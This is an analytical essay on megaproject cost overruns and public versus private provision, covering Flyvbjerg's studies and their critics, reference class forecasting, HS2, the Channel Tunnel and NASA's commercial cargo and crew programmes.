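The collection includes only projects that left usable records, so it is not a random sample. Flyvbjerg thinks this makes the averages too low, since managers of bad projects have reasons to keep their figures private. That is plausible, but nobody can check it without the missing figures. All 2,062 investments were public, so the collection can't show whether private owners would have done better.

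### One success in a thousand, or one in 200?

Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, estimated that only about one megaproject in a thousand meets its budget, its schedule and its promised benefits. He reasoned that about one in ten meets each target, and then multiplied the three rates:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

This calculation is correct only if the three results are independent, so that meeting the budget makes a project no more likely to finish on time. Flyvbjerg's finding about slow projects suggests that they are not. Suppose one project in ten meets its budget, half of those also finish on time, and half of those also deliver their benefits. Then the success rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 in a thousand. If the same tenth of projects met all three targets, it would be 100 in a thousand. Flyvbjerg considered that his rates might be too low and calculated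 that eight projects in a thousand would meet all three targets if two in ten met each one, but this also assumes independence.

He later had enough data to count successes directly. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects, of which about one in 200 met all three targets. That is five times the earlier estimate. Correlation between the targets may explain only part of the difference, because the database also covers more kinds of project.

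Neither figure shows how badly projects fail, because a tunnel that opens a month late misses its target, and so does one that costs three times its budget. The averages in the table are better for judging how much money is at stake.

### Optimism, deception and honest error

Flyvbjerg blames overruns mainly on optimism bias, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar projects have gone, and on strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval.

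Flyvbjerg and Bester describe a conversation with the head of a large infrastructure company, who blamed an overrun on delays, unexpected geology and rising prices. They replied that these are familiar hazards of building railways and that the company had no good reason to assume it would avoid them. On this view, bad ground is a cause of the overrun, but the root cause is that planners keep underestimating the risk of bad ground.

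The evidence for deception comes mostly from interviews. The American planning scholar Martin Wachs spoke to a planner who had repeatedly lowered cost figures and raised passenger figures to please a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, defended the practice in a 2013 newspaper column, writing that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment", and that the idea is to dig a hole so big that somebody has to pay to fill it.

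Competition for funds can make cost overruns worse. Suppose two proposed railways would each cost £150 million, but one promoter estimates £140 million and the other £100 million. A minister who believes both estimates will choose the second railway, which then goes 50% over budget. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest".

Unusual designs add to the problem. Planners who think their project is unique see little reason to study how others turned out, and if it really is new, they have less experience to draw on. Atif Ansar and Flyvbjerg later used the contrast between one-off and repeated designs to compare NASA with SpaceX.

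Other researchers dispute much of this. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, criticized the 2002 study's method of measuring overruns, its sample and its claims about lying.

Some researchers would measure overruns from the budget at the time of the contract, not from the approval decision, which usually comes earlier. If ministers approve a road at £100 million, sign a contract two years later at £130 million and finally pay £143 million, the overrun is 43% from the decision but only 10% from the contract. The contract price is the better baseline for judging the builder. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) replied that the earlier estimate is better for judging whether ministers knew what they were approving.

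The critics also argued that 258 projects were too few and did not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the 2002 study had acknowledged that its sample was unrepresentative, and that sample size can't be a problem once a result is statistically significant. That answers the complaint about size but not the one about selection, because a large sample can still be unrepresentative. Their better answer was that other samples look similar. In one of Love's own studies, 55 of 58 Australian transport projects went over budget, even when he measured from the contract.

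The critics had also cited a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most projects finish close to their announced cost. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the institute assumed no early overrun on the 68% of projects that had no early cost data, and it removed 56 projects with very large overruns from a set of 542. In the 51 projects whose figures it collected by hand, 65% went over cost, and the average overrun was 52%.

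The argument about deception is harder to settle. TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* quotes the critics as saying that no evidence supports delusion and deception "as the main explanations" for low estimates. The interviews show that some planners lie, but they can't establish what share of overruns lying causes.

Flyvbjerg's side also argues that honest mistakes would fall in both directions, whereas most estimates are too low. But choosing projects because they look cheap can produce the same pattern, even if the estimators are unbiased. Suppose three railways would each cost £100 million, and honest estimators put them at £80 million, £100 million and £120 million. If the government builds only the one with the lowest estimate, it will go 25% over budget, although the estimates were right on average. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that selection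 could have this effect, and that they can't rule it out with their data because abandoned projects have no final cost.

Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time and cost of one's own plans, comes from flawed methods. The overruns themselves appear to be real, since several independent samples show them. It is still unclear how much of the overrun comes from optimism, how much from lying, and how much from choosing whatever looks cheapest.

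### Reference class forecasting

A government can correct its estimates without knowing why they are too low. Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster looks at how far similar projects departed from their estimates and adjusts the new estimate to match.

Suppose planners estimate that a new railway will cost £1 billion. The forecaster first collects comparable finished railways and works out each one's overrun. Here are ten invented results, from best to worst:

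−5%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 65%, 90%, 140%

The average overrun is 45%, about the same as for rail in the 2004 paper. The government then decides how much risk of going over budget it will accept. If it accepts an even chance of staying within budget, it adds 35%, halfway between the fifth and sixth results, and budgets £1.35 billion. If it wants an 80% chance, it adds 65%, because eight of the ten railways went over by 65% or less, and budgets £1.65 billion. Finally, the government compares the corrected cost with the expected benefits, which need the same kind of correction, and decides whether it still wants the railway.

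The method shows ministers the railway's likely cost while they can still say no, but it doesn't make the railway cheaper. Its accuracy depends on choosing the right railways to compare against. A promoter who can exclude the two worst as "not really similar" can cut the average overrun in the comparison group from 45% to about 28%.

Planners can also game the correction. If they know that officials will add 65%, they can submit £800 million instead of £1 billion, and the corrected budget falls from £1.65 billion to £1.32 billion. Flyvbjerg and Bester therefore also want independent audits, rewards for accurate forecasters and penalties for inaccurate ones. They cite evaluations in which the method beat conventional forecasting.

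### Public owners, private owners and state companies

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl tested the common belief that private owners control costs better. They grouped the projects by type of owner: private companies, state-owned enterprises, and "other public" owners, usually ministries that paid for the projects from the public budget.

Ownership was established for 183 of the 258 projects, but private and public ownership could be compared only on 15 bridges and tunnels. Every road was in the "other public" group, and no private company owned any of the railways.

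| Owner of bridge or tunnel | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 4 | 34% | 30 points |
| State-owned enterprise | 3 | 110% | 72 points |
| Other public | 8 | 23% | 34 points |

Projects under ordinary public ownership had slightly smaller cost overruns than private ones, but the difference could easily be chance. If ownership made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 59% of the time (p = 0.589). A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the table, runs from private overruns 34 percentage points lower than public ones to 55 points higher. The data are therefore consistent with a large advantage for either form of ownership.

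The state-owned enterprises stand out more. Across all three groups, differences this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time (p = 0.028). But there were only three state-owned enterprise projects, and their results varied widely. The difference was not statistically significant when Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared these three with the "other public" group alone (p = 0.162) or with private and other public projects together (p = 0.176).

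They also compared 25 railways, nine belonging to state-owned enterprises and sixteen to other public owners. In high-speed rail, the state-owned enterprises went over budget by 88% on average and the other public owners by 15%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). However, three Japanese projects strongly influenced that result, so the cause may be something about building in Japan. In urban rail, the state-owned enterprises had a lower average overrun, 36% against 54%, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.179).

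Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that state-owned enterprises "fall between two stools". Legislators and journalists can examine a ministry's project in the public budget, and a private company faces competitors and investors who can lose their money. A state-owned enterprise may escape both kinds of pressure. They therefore concluded that the type of accountability seems to matter more than the type of ownership.

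That idea makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. The study did not measure how accountable each project was, and the results for urban railways are evidence against it. The comparison undermines confident claims that private ownership prevents overruns, but it is too small to show that ownership has no effect.

### The Channel Tunnel and HS2

Private and public projects can fail in similar ways, as two British railways show. A private company, Eurotunnel, built and owned the rail tunnel between Britain and France. When it first sold shares to the public, it told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. According to Flyvbjerg, construction costs were 80% over budget in real terms, financing costs were 140% over, and revenues were half the company's forecast. He also cites a later evaluation that found the British economy would have been better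 off without the tunnel.

The public example is High Speed Two (HS2), the line that the British government is building between London and Birmingham. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander (2026), reports in *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* that the whole line will cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. This range combines what the government has already paid with future costs before inflation. In 2019 prices, the range is £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, compared with the previous government's range of £35 billion to £45 billion. The increase is about 103% at the low end and 83% at the high end, so HS2's overrun in real terms is similar to the Channel Tunnel's or somewhat larger.

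Alexander expects the first trains between west London and Birmingham to run between May 2036 and October 2039, and the full line, from Euston station in central London to the main line north of Birmingham, to open between May 2040 and December 2043. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) still used the top cost figure and the 2040–43 opening dates in September 2026. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) describes these estimates as highly uncertain, and HS2 Ltd, the government company in charge, does not expect to have firmer ones until spring 2027.

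Alexander attributed about a third of the increase in the headline figures to inflation and the rest to underestimation, inefficient delivery and necessary work that the plan had left out. In the academic dispute, Love can cite the changes in the work, and Flyvbjerg can reply that planners should have expected them. Inefficient delivery is a separate problem, because a better forecast would have revealed its cost without removing it.

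HS2 was also originally designed to run trains at 360 km/h, a speed at which no railway in the world operates. In May 2026, the government reduced the planned speed to 320 km/h, mainly to avoid the risk and expense of proving that the higher speed was safe. HS2 Ltd estimates that this will save between £1 billion and £2.5 billion. The National Audit Office puts the loss from slower journeys at around £1.3 billion.

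Flyvbjerg and Bester list Britain among the countries that require reference class forecasting. Requiring the method clearly isn't enough to prevent a very low estimate, though we can't judge from one project how well it works in general.

Private firms do most of the construction on HS2, so its problems also concern how a government manages contractors. The National Audit Office found that HS2 Ltd had not understood its suppliers' work or managed its contracts well enough, which weakened its position when it tried to renegotiate them in 2024. HS2 Ltd later reviewed past bills and found about £500 million of costs that the contracts did not allow. A fixed price or a well-designed incentive would not have made up for HS2 Ltd's inability to tell what it was paying for.

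HS2 Ltd is closer to a state-owned enterprise than to an ordinary ministry project, but it does not clearly support the "two stools" idea because it has had a great deal of public scrutiny. Auditors have examined it repeatedly, Parliament has questioned its managers, and ministers receive regular reports. The auditors could publish their findings, but only ministers could stop or change the project. Accountability therefore requires not only transparency but also someone with both the power and a reason to act on bad news.

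The two railways differ most clearly in who paid. Eurotunnel's investors lost money when the company became insolvent, in effect subsidising the passengers, while taxpayers bear most of HS2's overrun. This is a good argument for private ownership even if private projects go over budget just as often, since the investors had chosen to take the risk. But it holds only if the contract leaves the risk with investors. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) complains that the government has given up majority control of the nuclear plant while the public bears most of the risk.

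### From railways to uncertain risks

Overruns of this size would also matter for work on long-horizon risks. Suppose a government plans a protective project expected to cost $50 million and reduce expected harm by $100 million. If its forecasts are off by the average errors for rail, the cost rises to $70 million and the benefit falls to $66 million, so the project is no longer worth building.

A railway's owner can soon judge whether the project succeeded by comparing passenger numbers with the forecast. A protection against a rare disaster is harder to judge, because even if it were useless, twenty years would probably pass without a disaster to reveal this. An agency could finish such a protection on time and within budget without anyone knowing whether it works. The evidence on megaprojects is therefore a better guide to the cost of building protections than to their value.

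Reference class forecasting has a similar limit. A government that wants to build a laboratory can look up what other laboratories cost, but there may be no earlier cases to show how often a new technology causes a catastrophe. The government could still ask a narrower question, such as how often developers' early safety estimates for other technologies were too optimistic. The answer would depend heavily on which technologies it chose.

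The incentive to give optimistic estimates does carry over to technology risk, and it affects both public and private actors. Eurotunnel needed investors, and the local politician in Wachs's interview needed a federal grant. A company seeking permission to sell a new technology has a similar reason to understate the danger, and a research group competing for donations has a reason to exaggerate what its work will prevent. In each case, the people deciding need an estimate from someone who does not gain from approval.

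Projects need a serious check before most of the money is spent. If Britain's transport department had known HS2's current cost in 2020, it would have expected only 30p to 40p of benefit for each pound spent. In 2026, the department estimated that finishing the line would return between £1.50 and £6.40 per pound. Both calculations can be right, because the later one leaves out money already spent and counts the cost of cancelling, such as making the land safe again. Similarly, if a dangerous technology gets its first serious check after a government or company has spent most of the money, going ahead may look worthwhile even though nobody would have started the project knowing the danger.

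## Buying cargo flights: NASA, SpaceX and Orbital Sciences

Paying for a project in small steps can force an early check on it. Between 2006 and 2013, NASA paid three companies this way as they developed spacecraft to carry supplies to the International Space Station. Two succeeded, and the third failed after costing NASA about $32 million. People who favour private provision often cite the programme because SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for much less than NASA's cost model predicted. The lowest figure, a tenth of the prediction, probably exaggerates the saving, and private ownership is only one of several possible reasons for it.

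### NASA as an investor

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, President George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttle once the International Space Station was complete. NASA then needed another way to deliver cargo. In 2005 its administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million to help companies develop one. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014) tells the history of the programme, usually called COTS.

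The money was not nearly enough to develop a launch system, especially once NASA had divided it between companies. NASA deliberately provided too little because it wanted each company to raise the rest from investors and look for other customers. It hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, to teach its engineers how investors choose companies. He told them that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical ability, which contradicted what they had learned about picking contractors.

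NASA's lawyers wrote the agreements under a power in the agency's 1958 founding law to enter into "other transactions", instead of using ordinary purchasing contracts. Each agreement set out milestones, with a payment for each. NASA paid only after the company had reached the milestone, so the company bore any cost overrun. Some early milestones required the company to raise a certain amount of private money, and if it missed them, NASA could leave before it had spent much. But NASA gave up its usual right to cancel whenever it liked, which made the companies safer to invest in.

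NASA also specified little about how companies should deliver cargo. A company that wanted to carry cargo inside a capsule had to show that it could deliver 8,400 kg a year to low-Earth orbit, but it could choose the size of the capsule, the number of flights and the launch site. NASA had thousands of requirements for any vehicle that approached the station, but a small team reduced them to a document of about 130 pages, and companies could argue for changing or dropping a requirement. Companies also kept far more of the rights to their inventions than NASA contractors usually do.

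In August 2006, NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Kistler could not raise its share of the money, so NASA ended the agreement in October 2007, having paid the company $32.1 million. NASA replaced it with Orbital Sciences (later Orbital ATK) in February 2008. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012, and Orbital's Cygnus followed in September 2013.

*An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, a detailed 2017 study by NASA cost analyst Edgar Zapata, puts the agency's eventual spending on the programme at about $800 million in the prices of the day, 60% more than the original $500 million. The agreements protected NASA from the companies' overruns, but they did not stop it from adding money. Developing the two systems cost $1.9 billion in total. NASA and the state of Virginia, which owns Orbital's launch pad, paid 47% of that. SpaceX received $396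 million from NASA and put in $454 million itself.

### The supply contracts

NASA paid for development through COTS and bought the deliveries under separate fixed-price contracts. It signed the first two in 2008, before either company had flown its cargo craft. SpaceX was to make 12 flights for $1.6 billion and Orbital 8 flights for $1.9 billion. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station* (2018), NASA later extended these contracts to 31 flights for $5.93 billion. SpaceX's flights cost $152 million each on average and Orbital's $263 million.

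The companies were responsible for their own designs and launches. NASA monitored their work but approved few of their decisions until a spacecraft came near the station, where it had to meet 444 requirements. NASA could hold back its cargo without penalty if it doubted a flight's safety. It paid no more than 80% of the price before launch and kept the rest if the cargo did not arrive.

Both companies lost a flight. In October 2014, Orbital's rocket failed seconds after liftoff, destroying $51 million of cargo and causing $15 million of damage to the launch pad. A turbopump had failed in a Russian engine that was about 40 years old. NASA's investigators thought Orbital could have understood the engine better, while Orbital blamed a manufacturing defect. Before the accident, NASA had seen little of the turbopump's design because a subcontractor treated it as proprietary. In June 2015, SpaceX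 lost a rocket carrying $118 million of cargo because it had used an off-the-shelf part not designed for extreme cold.

NASA had no insurance on the cargo, so it bore most of those losses. Still, 20 of the first 22 flights delivered their cargo, which NASA's managers considered a good result for new rockets.

In 2016, NASA signed a second round of contracts with SpaceX, Orbital and a third company, Sierra Nevada. NASA's Office of Inspector General compared the cost of the first round with the projected cost of the second.

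| | First round | Second round (2016 projection) |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 31 | 21 |
| Total cost | $5.93 billion | $6.31 billion |
| Average cost per flight | $191 million | $301 million |
| Total cargo capacity | 93,800 kg | 87,900 kg |
| Cost per kg of capacity | $63,200 | $71,800 |

The average cost per kilogram rose by 14%. Contract prices are not adjusted for inflation, and NASA's price index rose by about 17% between 2008 and 2017, so inflation may explain the whole increase. Compared with each company's last flights in the first round, SpaceX's price per kilogram rose by about 50%, while Orbital's fell by about 15%.

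SpaceX said its price rose partly because NASA now wanted more usable space inside the capsule, longer missions, faster loading and up to $100 million of insurance on each flight. The company also said it understood its costs better after several years of flying cargo. This suggests that its first prices were too low, which matters for claims about how well it kept to budget.

NASA's own choices also raised the cost. Splitting the work among three companies meant smaller discounts from each, and NASA had not calculated the full cost of adding the third. When the auditors did, they found that half of the possible pairs of suppliers would have cost several hundred million dollars less than the cheapest set of three. NASA replied that the extra security was worth the money. That was reasonable, since both of its first suppliers had recently lost rockets, but NASA should have calculated the full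 cost before deciding.

NASA also made limited use of competition. By the end of 2017, it had ordered 39 flights in the two rounds without ever asking the suppliers to bid against each other for a flight. It did ask companies to compete for launches of its science satellites. After Falcon 9 became eligible for those contests in 2013, the price of a basic Atlas V, the established rocket, fell by about $20 million per launch. A private company also supplied the Atlas V, so private ownership had not been enough to keep its price down.

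### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

The claim that SpaceX was ten times cheaper comes from an estimate NASA sent to Congress. NASA's *Commercial Market Assessment for Crew and Cargo Systems* (2011) reported that SpaceX had spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9, plus $90 million on Falcon 1, an earlier rocket that contributed to it. NASA verified the $390 million total. Its own model predicted that the same rocket would cost $4.0 billion under the agency's traditional approach and $1.7 billion under a more commercial one.

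The model, NAFCOM, is parametric, which means that it estimates a new project's cost from the features of old ones. In a very simple version, analysts might collect past rockets and fit an equation such as

cost = a × mass^b

If b were 0.6, doubling a rocket's mass would raise its expected cost by about 52%, since 2^0.6 is 1.52. NAFCOM uses many more features, including manufacturing methods, the amount of testing and how closely the government supervises the contractor. It draws on more than 130 NASA and Air Force projects.

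NASA acknowledged that the database contained no commercial projects. The $4.0 billion figure is therefore a fair guide to the cost of the agency's past methods, but analysts had to estimate the effect of commercial methods by changing the model's settings. About a third of the $4.0 billion was the contractor's fee, programme support and contingency (an allowance for things going wrong).

NASA's analysts then visited SpaceX and found mistakes in what they had entered. They had counted some of the rocket's structure as electronics, and had not realised how much SpaceX had reused from Falcon 1 or bought off the shelf. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) contains the new results, in millions of dollars at 2010 prices:

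| | Fixed-price | Cost-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket stages and integration | 443 | 900 |
| Contractor's fee | 0 | 104 |
| Programme support | 0 | 94 |
| Contingency | 0 | 285 |
| Total | 443 | 1,383 |

The estimate for a traditional contract fell from $4.0 billion to about $1.4 billion. SpaceX's $390 million is still only 28% of the lower estimate. The true saving could be larger, because NASA warned that neither estimate included everything a real agency budget would.

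The table is weak evidence that fixed-price contracts caused the saving. About half of the gap between the two columns is fee, support and contingency, which the analysts left out of the fixed-price estimate. The rest arises because they assumed stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management and no government oversight for the fixed-price version, and the reverse for the cost-plus version. Since they built the advantages of a fixed price into the model, its results can't show that those advantages exist. The fixed-price total is close to what SpaceX spent, but the analysts already knew that figure when they revised their inputs.

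In its report to Congress, NASA said it was difficult to determine exactly why the real cost was so low. SpaceX credited its small workforce, its efficient use of buildings and equipment, and its practice of making parts itself. It estimated that each dollar of work it sent to a subcontractor cost it $3 to $5, including the subcontractor's overheads and profit.

### Cargo flights compared with the shuttle

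The price of deliveries is a better test than the model because it is what NASA actually paid. Zapata divided the cost of the flights by the cargo that had reached the station by mid-2017. He included NASA's management costs and the cost of failed flights, which delivered nothing. In 2017 prices, SpaceX delivered cargo for $89,000 per kg and Orbital for $135,000. If the shuttle had stayed in service and delivered the same cargo in two flights a year, it would have cost about $272,000 per kg, two to three times as much.

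That result depends on how often the shuttle flies. Most of its costs were fixed, since NASA had to keep the staff and buildings however few flights it made. Zapata's figures imply a yearly cost of about $4,647 million plus $399 million per flight. With the shuttle's usual load of 13,841 kg, this gives:

| Shuttle flights a year | Yearly cost | Cargo delivered | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0 billion | 13,841 kg | $365,000 |
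| 2 | $5.4 billion | 27,682 kg | $197,000 |
| 5 | $6.6 billion | 69,205 kg | $96,000 |

At five flights a year, the shuttle would have been cheaper than Orbital and only slightly more expensive than SpaceX. But those flights would have carried 69,000 kg a year, and the station needed only about 20,000 kg. Zapata compares this to buying a whole bolt of cloth when you need a few yards. Much of the saving therefore came from using a vehicle of the right size, which a government could also have built.

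The shuttle carried astronauts and cargo on the same flights, so charging its whole cost to cargo is unfair. Zapata also compared the shuttle with commercial cargo and crew flights together, and estimated that the commercial flights would cost a little under 40% as much per year. He had to estimate the crew prices because no company had yet flown a crew for NASA.

Other comparisons give a much bigger saving. Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, calculated that the shuttle cost $54,500 per kg to low-Earth orbit and Falcon 9 $2,720, a factor of 20. He divided Falcon 9's advertised price by the most it can lift. A delivery to the station also needs a capsule, which is heavy and expensive, and Dragon usually ran out of room before it reached its weight limit. Jones's figure is useful for satellite launches, but the saving on station cargo was a factor of two or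 three.

### The comparison of 203 missions

*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) makes the broadest comparison, covering 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 and 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021. It concludes that SpaceX's approach was "10X cheaper and 2X faster". It compares launch and development costs, cost overruns, the time from the final decision or contract to the first successful launch, delays, and launches per year. It has data on cost overruns for only 118 of the NASA missions and 16 of the SpaceX missions.

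| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 90% | 1% |
| Median cost overrun | 46% | 1.5% |
| Missions over budget | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
| Average time to launch | 82 months | 49 months |
| Average schedule overrun | 57% | 40% |
| Missions behind schedule | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |

SpaceX was clearly faster than NASA, by a factor of 1.7, but their schedule overruns did not differ significantly (p = 0.48). SpaceX also increased its launches quickly, reaching 31 in 2021, compared with NASA's record of 42 in 1964.

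The evidence for "10X cheaper" is weaker. Ansar and Flyvbjerg give no average cost for the 203 missions. For development, they rely on NASA's first estimate for Falcon 9, without the later correction. For launches, they compare SpaceX's large Falcon Heavy rocket with several others, and the results vary too much for a single multiple to summarise. They find that Falcon Heavy costs 44 times less per kilogram than the shuttle, but only 4 times less than Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon in 1969.

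The overruns for NASA and SpaceX are measured from different baselines. For NASA, Ansar and Flyvbjerg started from the estimate at the final investment decision, but for SpaceX they had to start from its winning bid, which usually comes later. Flyvbjerg had criticised this same mixing of baselines in his dispute over transport projects. He and Ansar acknowledge that it probably favours SpaceX.

They also measured what SpaceX's customers paid, which under a fixed-price contract excludes the company's own overruns. Suppose SpaceX bids $100 million for a flight that ends up costing it $130 million. The customer's overrun is zero, and SpaceX loses $30 million. If SpaceX then charges $150 million under its next contract, the customer's overrun can again be zero. Ansar and Flyvbjerg found that SpaceX could not have survived charging a tenth of its costs, but their check would not detect a bid that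 was 30% too low. The price rise in the second round of cargo contracts makes such a bid plausible. The 1% figure is therefore good evidence that fixed prices protected the customers, but it does little to show that SpaceX predicted its own costs well.

#### Are the missions alike?

Ansar and Flyvbjerg treat NASA and SpaceX as having the same goal, putting payloads into space, but many NASA missions did much more. Mars Observer, one of the paper's examples, took 17 years to plan and build, carried eight scientific instruments worth $479 million, and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. SpaceX delivers other people's instruments, and a new scientific probe has more ways to go over budget than the twentieth flight of a cargo capsule, whoever builds it.

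The contrast still supports the narrower lesson that an agency should probably repeat a standard design when doing so meets its needs. NASA did not need a new vehicle for every load of food and spare parts. The comparison with SpaceX is of little use for a first-of-its-kind instrument.

#### Can one surviving firm stand for private firms?

SpaceX's first three launches failed, and its future was still in doubt in 2009. If it had gone bankrupt, nobody would now compare it with NASA. Suppose ten companies each spend $400 million on a rocket and only one succeeds. The successful company's accounts show a cost of $400 million, but the ten companies together have spent $4 billion. Taxpayers may still do well, because investors have paid for most of the failures. But the successful company's costs don't show how much the next company will need to spend.

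The cargo programme offers a slightly better sample, since NASA chose its three companies before it knew how they would do. One ran out of money, and another succeeded but charged 73% more per flight than SpaceX. An earlier partnership went worse. Hackler reports that in the 1990s NASA let companies choose their own designs for X-33, an experimental vehicle meant to lead to cheap reusable rockets. Lockheed Martin began work on it in 1996, and the project was cancelled in 2001. Giving companies freedom and public money can produce a success like SpaceX, but it usually doesn't.

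#### Repeatable design or private ownership?

Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute SpaceX's success to what they call a platform, meaning a design that a company can repeat, improve in small steps and adapt to new uses. SpaceX made one kind of engine, tested it, let it fail, fixed it and used the improved version on the next rocket, whereas NASA had to get everything right at the first attempt on its one-off projects. They do not credit private ownership. They write that theirs "is not a story of private success versus public failure", and they open with a British health service computer system whose budget grew from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion although private contractors did all the major planning and delivery.

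This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. SpaceX differed from NASA in its design strategy, owners, contracts, age and kind of work, and any of these could have lowered its costs. Orbital was also private, worked at fixed prices for the same customer, and flew a standard capsule repeatedly, yet it cost much more than SpaceX. So ownership, the contract and a repeatable capsule can't explain the gap between those two companies. Reusing rockets can't explain SpaceX's low early costs either, because it first flew a used one in 2017. Part of the answer may be that SpaceX was unusually well run, which would be hard for a government to bring about through policy.

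### The Space Launch System and Orion

NASA kept its older method, cost-plus contracts, to develop the vehicles for sending people to the Moon. These are the Space Launch System (SLS), a very large rocket, and the Orion capsule. Ansar and Flyvbjerg report that SLS cost more than $21.2 billion between 2011 and 2021, before its first flight, while developing Falcon Heavy cost $500 million to $750 million. NASA postponed the first SLS launch at least six times from 2016 on. The rocket first flew in November 2022, carrying an Orion without a crew.

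Flying it is expensive too. In a 2021 audit, NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches of SLS and Orion would cost $4.1 billion, not counting development. Part of the reason is the low number of flights. As with the shuttle, NASA has to pay for the factory and staff even when they produce very little. Zapata estimated that an Orion would cost about $1.7 billion if NASA bought fewer than one a year, $980 million if it bought one, and $654 million if it bought two.

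Developing Orion was expected to cost about $19.5 billion in 2017 prices, while NASA and SpaceX spent about $660 million developing the cargo Dragon. But Orion has to keep people alive on a trip to the Moon and back, whereas the first Dragon carried supplies a few hundred kilometres up. Apollo's main capsule, which did a job like Orion's, cost more than Orion, at roughly $27 billion in the same prices, so the mission may account for much of Orion's cost.

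NASA did not buy a rival system for the same mission at a fixed price, so nobody can say how much of the cost comes from the type of contract. A fixed price would also have been harder to agree on than for cargo flights. SpaceX had reason to invest its own money in Falcon 9 because it could also sell flights to satellite companies, whereas few customers besides governments want to send people to the Moon. But the government bore the cost of every delay, and NASA had no second supplier to turn to.

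### What stayed public

Private companies built the cargo craft, but they depended on the government in several ways:

- **A guaranteed customer.** NASA promised $3.5 billion of business before either company had flown to the station, which gave investors a reason to take part.
- **Early money.** NASA and Virginia paid nearly half of the development cost. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told Hackler that without NASA the company would probably be "limping instead of running".
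- **Research.** The companies could draw on decades of public work. Dragon's heat shield, for example, uses SpaceX's version of a material that NASA developed, and NASA's engineers knew from experience how to bring a spacecraft safely to the station.
- **Launch sites.** SpaceX launched from Cape Canaveral, and Orbital from a state-owned pad at a NASA facility in Virginia.
- **Acceptance of failure.** NASA expected new rockets to fail sometimes, and kept buying flights after both companies had lost one.

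NASA also kept much of the checking and enforcement. It decided whether a capsule could approach the station, and the FAA licensed the launches. NASA handed the companies the design, the day-to-day management and most of the risk of cost overruns. The programme is therefore good evidence for private building under public supervision.

Accepting failure may have been the hardest of these for a public agency. In the 1990s, NASA tried to build many small, cheap spacecraft under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". According to Ansar and Flyvbjerg, it returned to its old ways after just two of those programmes failed. The cargo programme survived its failures partly because it had two suppliers and carried no crew. NASA could also choose which rocket carried its irreplaceable equipment. It could set so few requirements in advance because it learned within days of each launch whether the cargo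 had arrived.

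## Buying crew flights: Crew Dragon, Starliner and NASA's remaining role

NASA kept buying cargo flights after each of its two suppliers had lost one, but it could not accept such losses with astronauts aboard. After the space shuttle retired in 2011, Russia's Soyuz capsule was the only way for people to reach the International Space Station. In 2010, NASA had started paying American companies to develop crewed spacecraft, and in 2014 it hired two of them, Boeing and SpaceX, to carry astronauts to the station at fixed prices. SpaceX has flown NASA's crews since 2020. Boeing has launched astronauts once, and they returned on a SpaceX capsule.

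### Two contracts for one job

Each firm had to finish its capsule, fly a crewed test, and then make six trips to the station with four astronauts aboard. The award sums appear in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of a June 2026 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG). Both firms agreed to have spacecraft ready by 2017, according to the OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*.

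| | SpaceX (Crew Dragon) | Boeing (Starliner) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Estimated cost per seat (2019) | About $55 million | About $90 million |
| Promised certification | 2017 | 2017 |
| First test without a crew | March 2019 | December 2019, repeated in May 2022 |
| First test with a crew | May 2020 | June 2024 |
| Actual certification | November 2020 | 2027 at the earliest |
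| Regular crew missions by September 2026 | 12 | 0 |

The seat costs come from NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). The auditors took the value of each contract, subtracted the cost of development, test flights and special studies, and divided the rest by 24 seats. For Boeing, $4.3 billion less $2.2 billion for development and tests leaves about $88 million a seat. For SpaceX, $2.5 billion less $1.2 billion leaves about $54 million. (These rounded figures ignore the smaller sums for special studies.)

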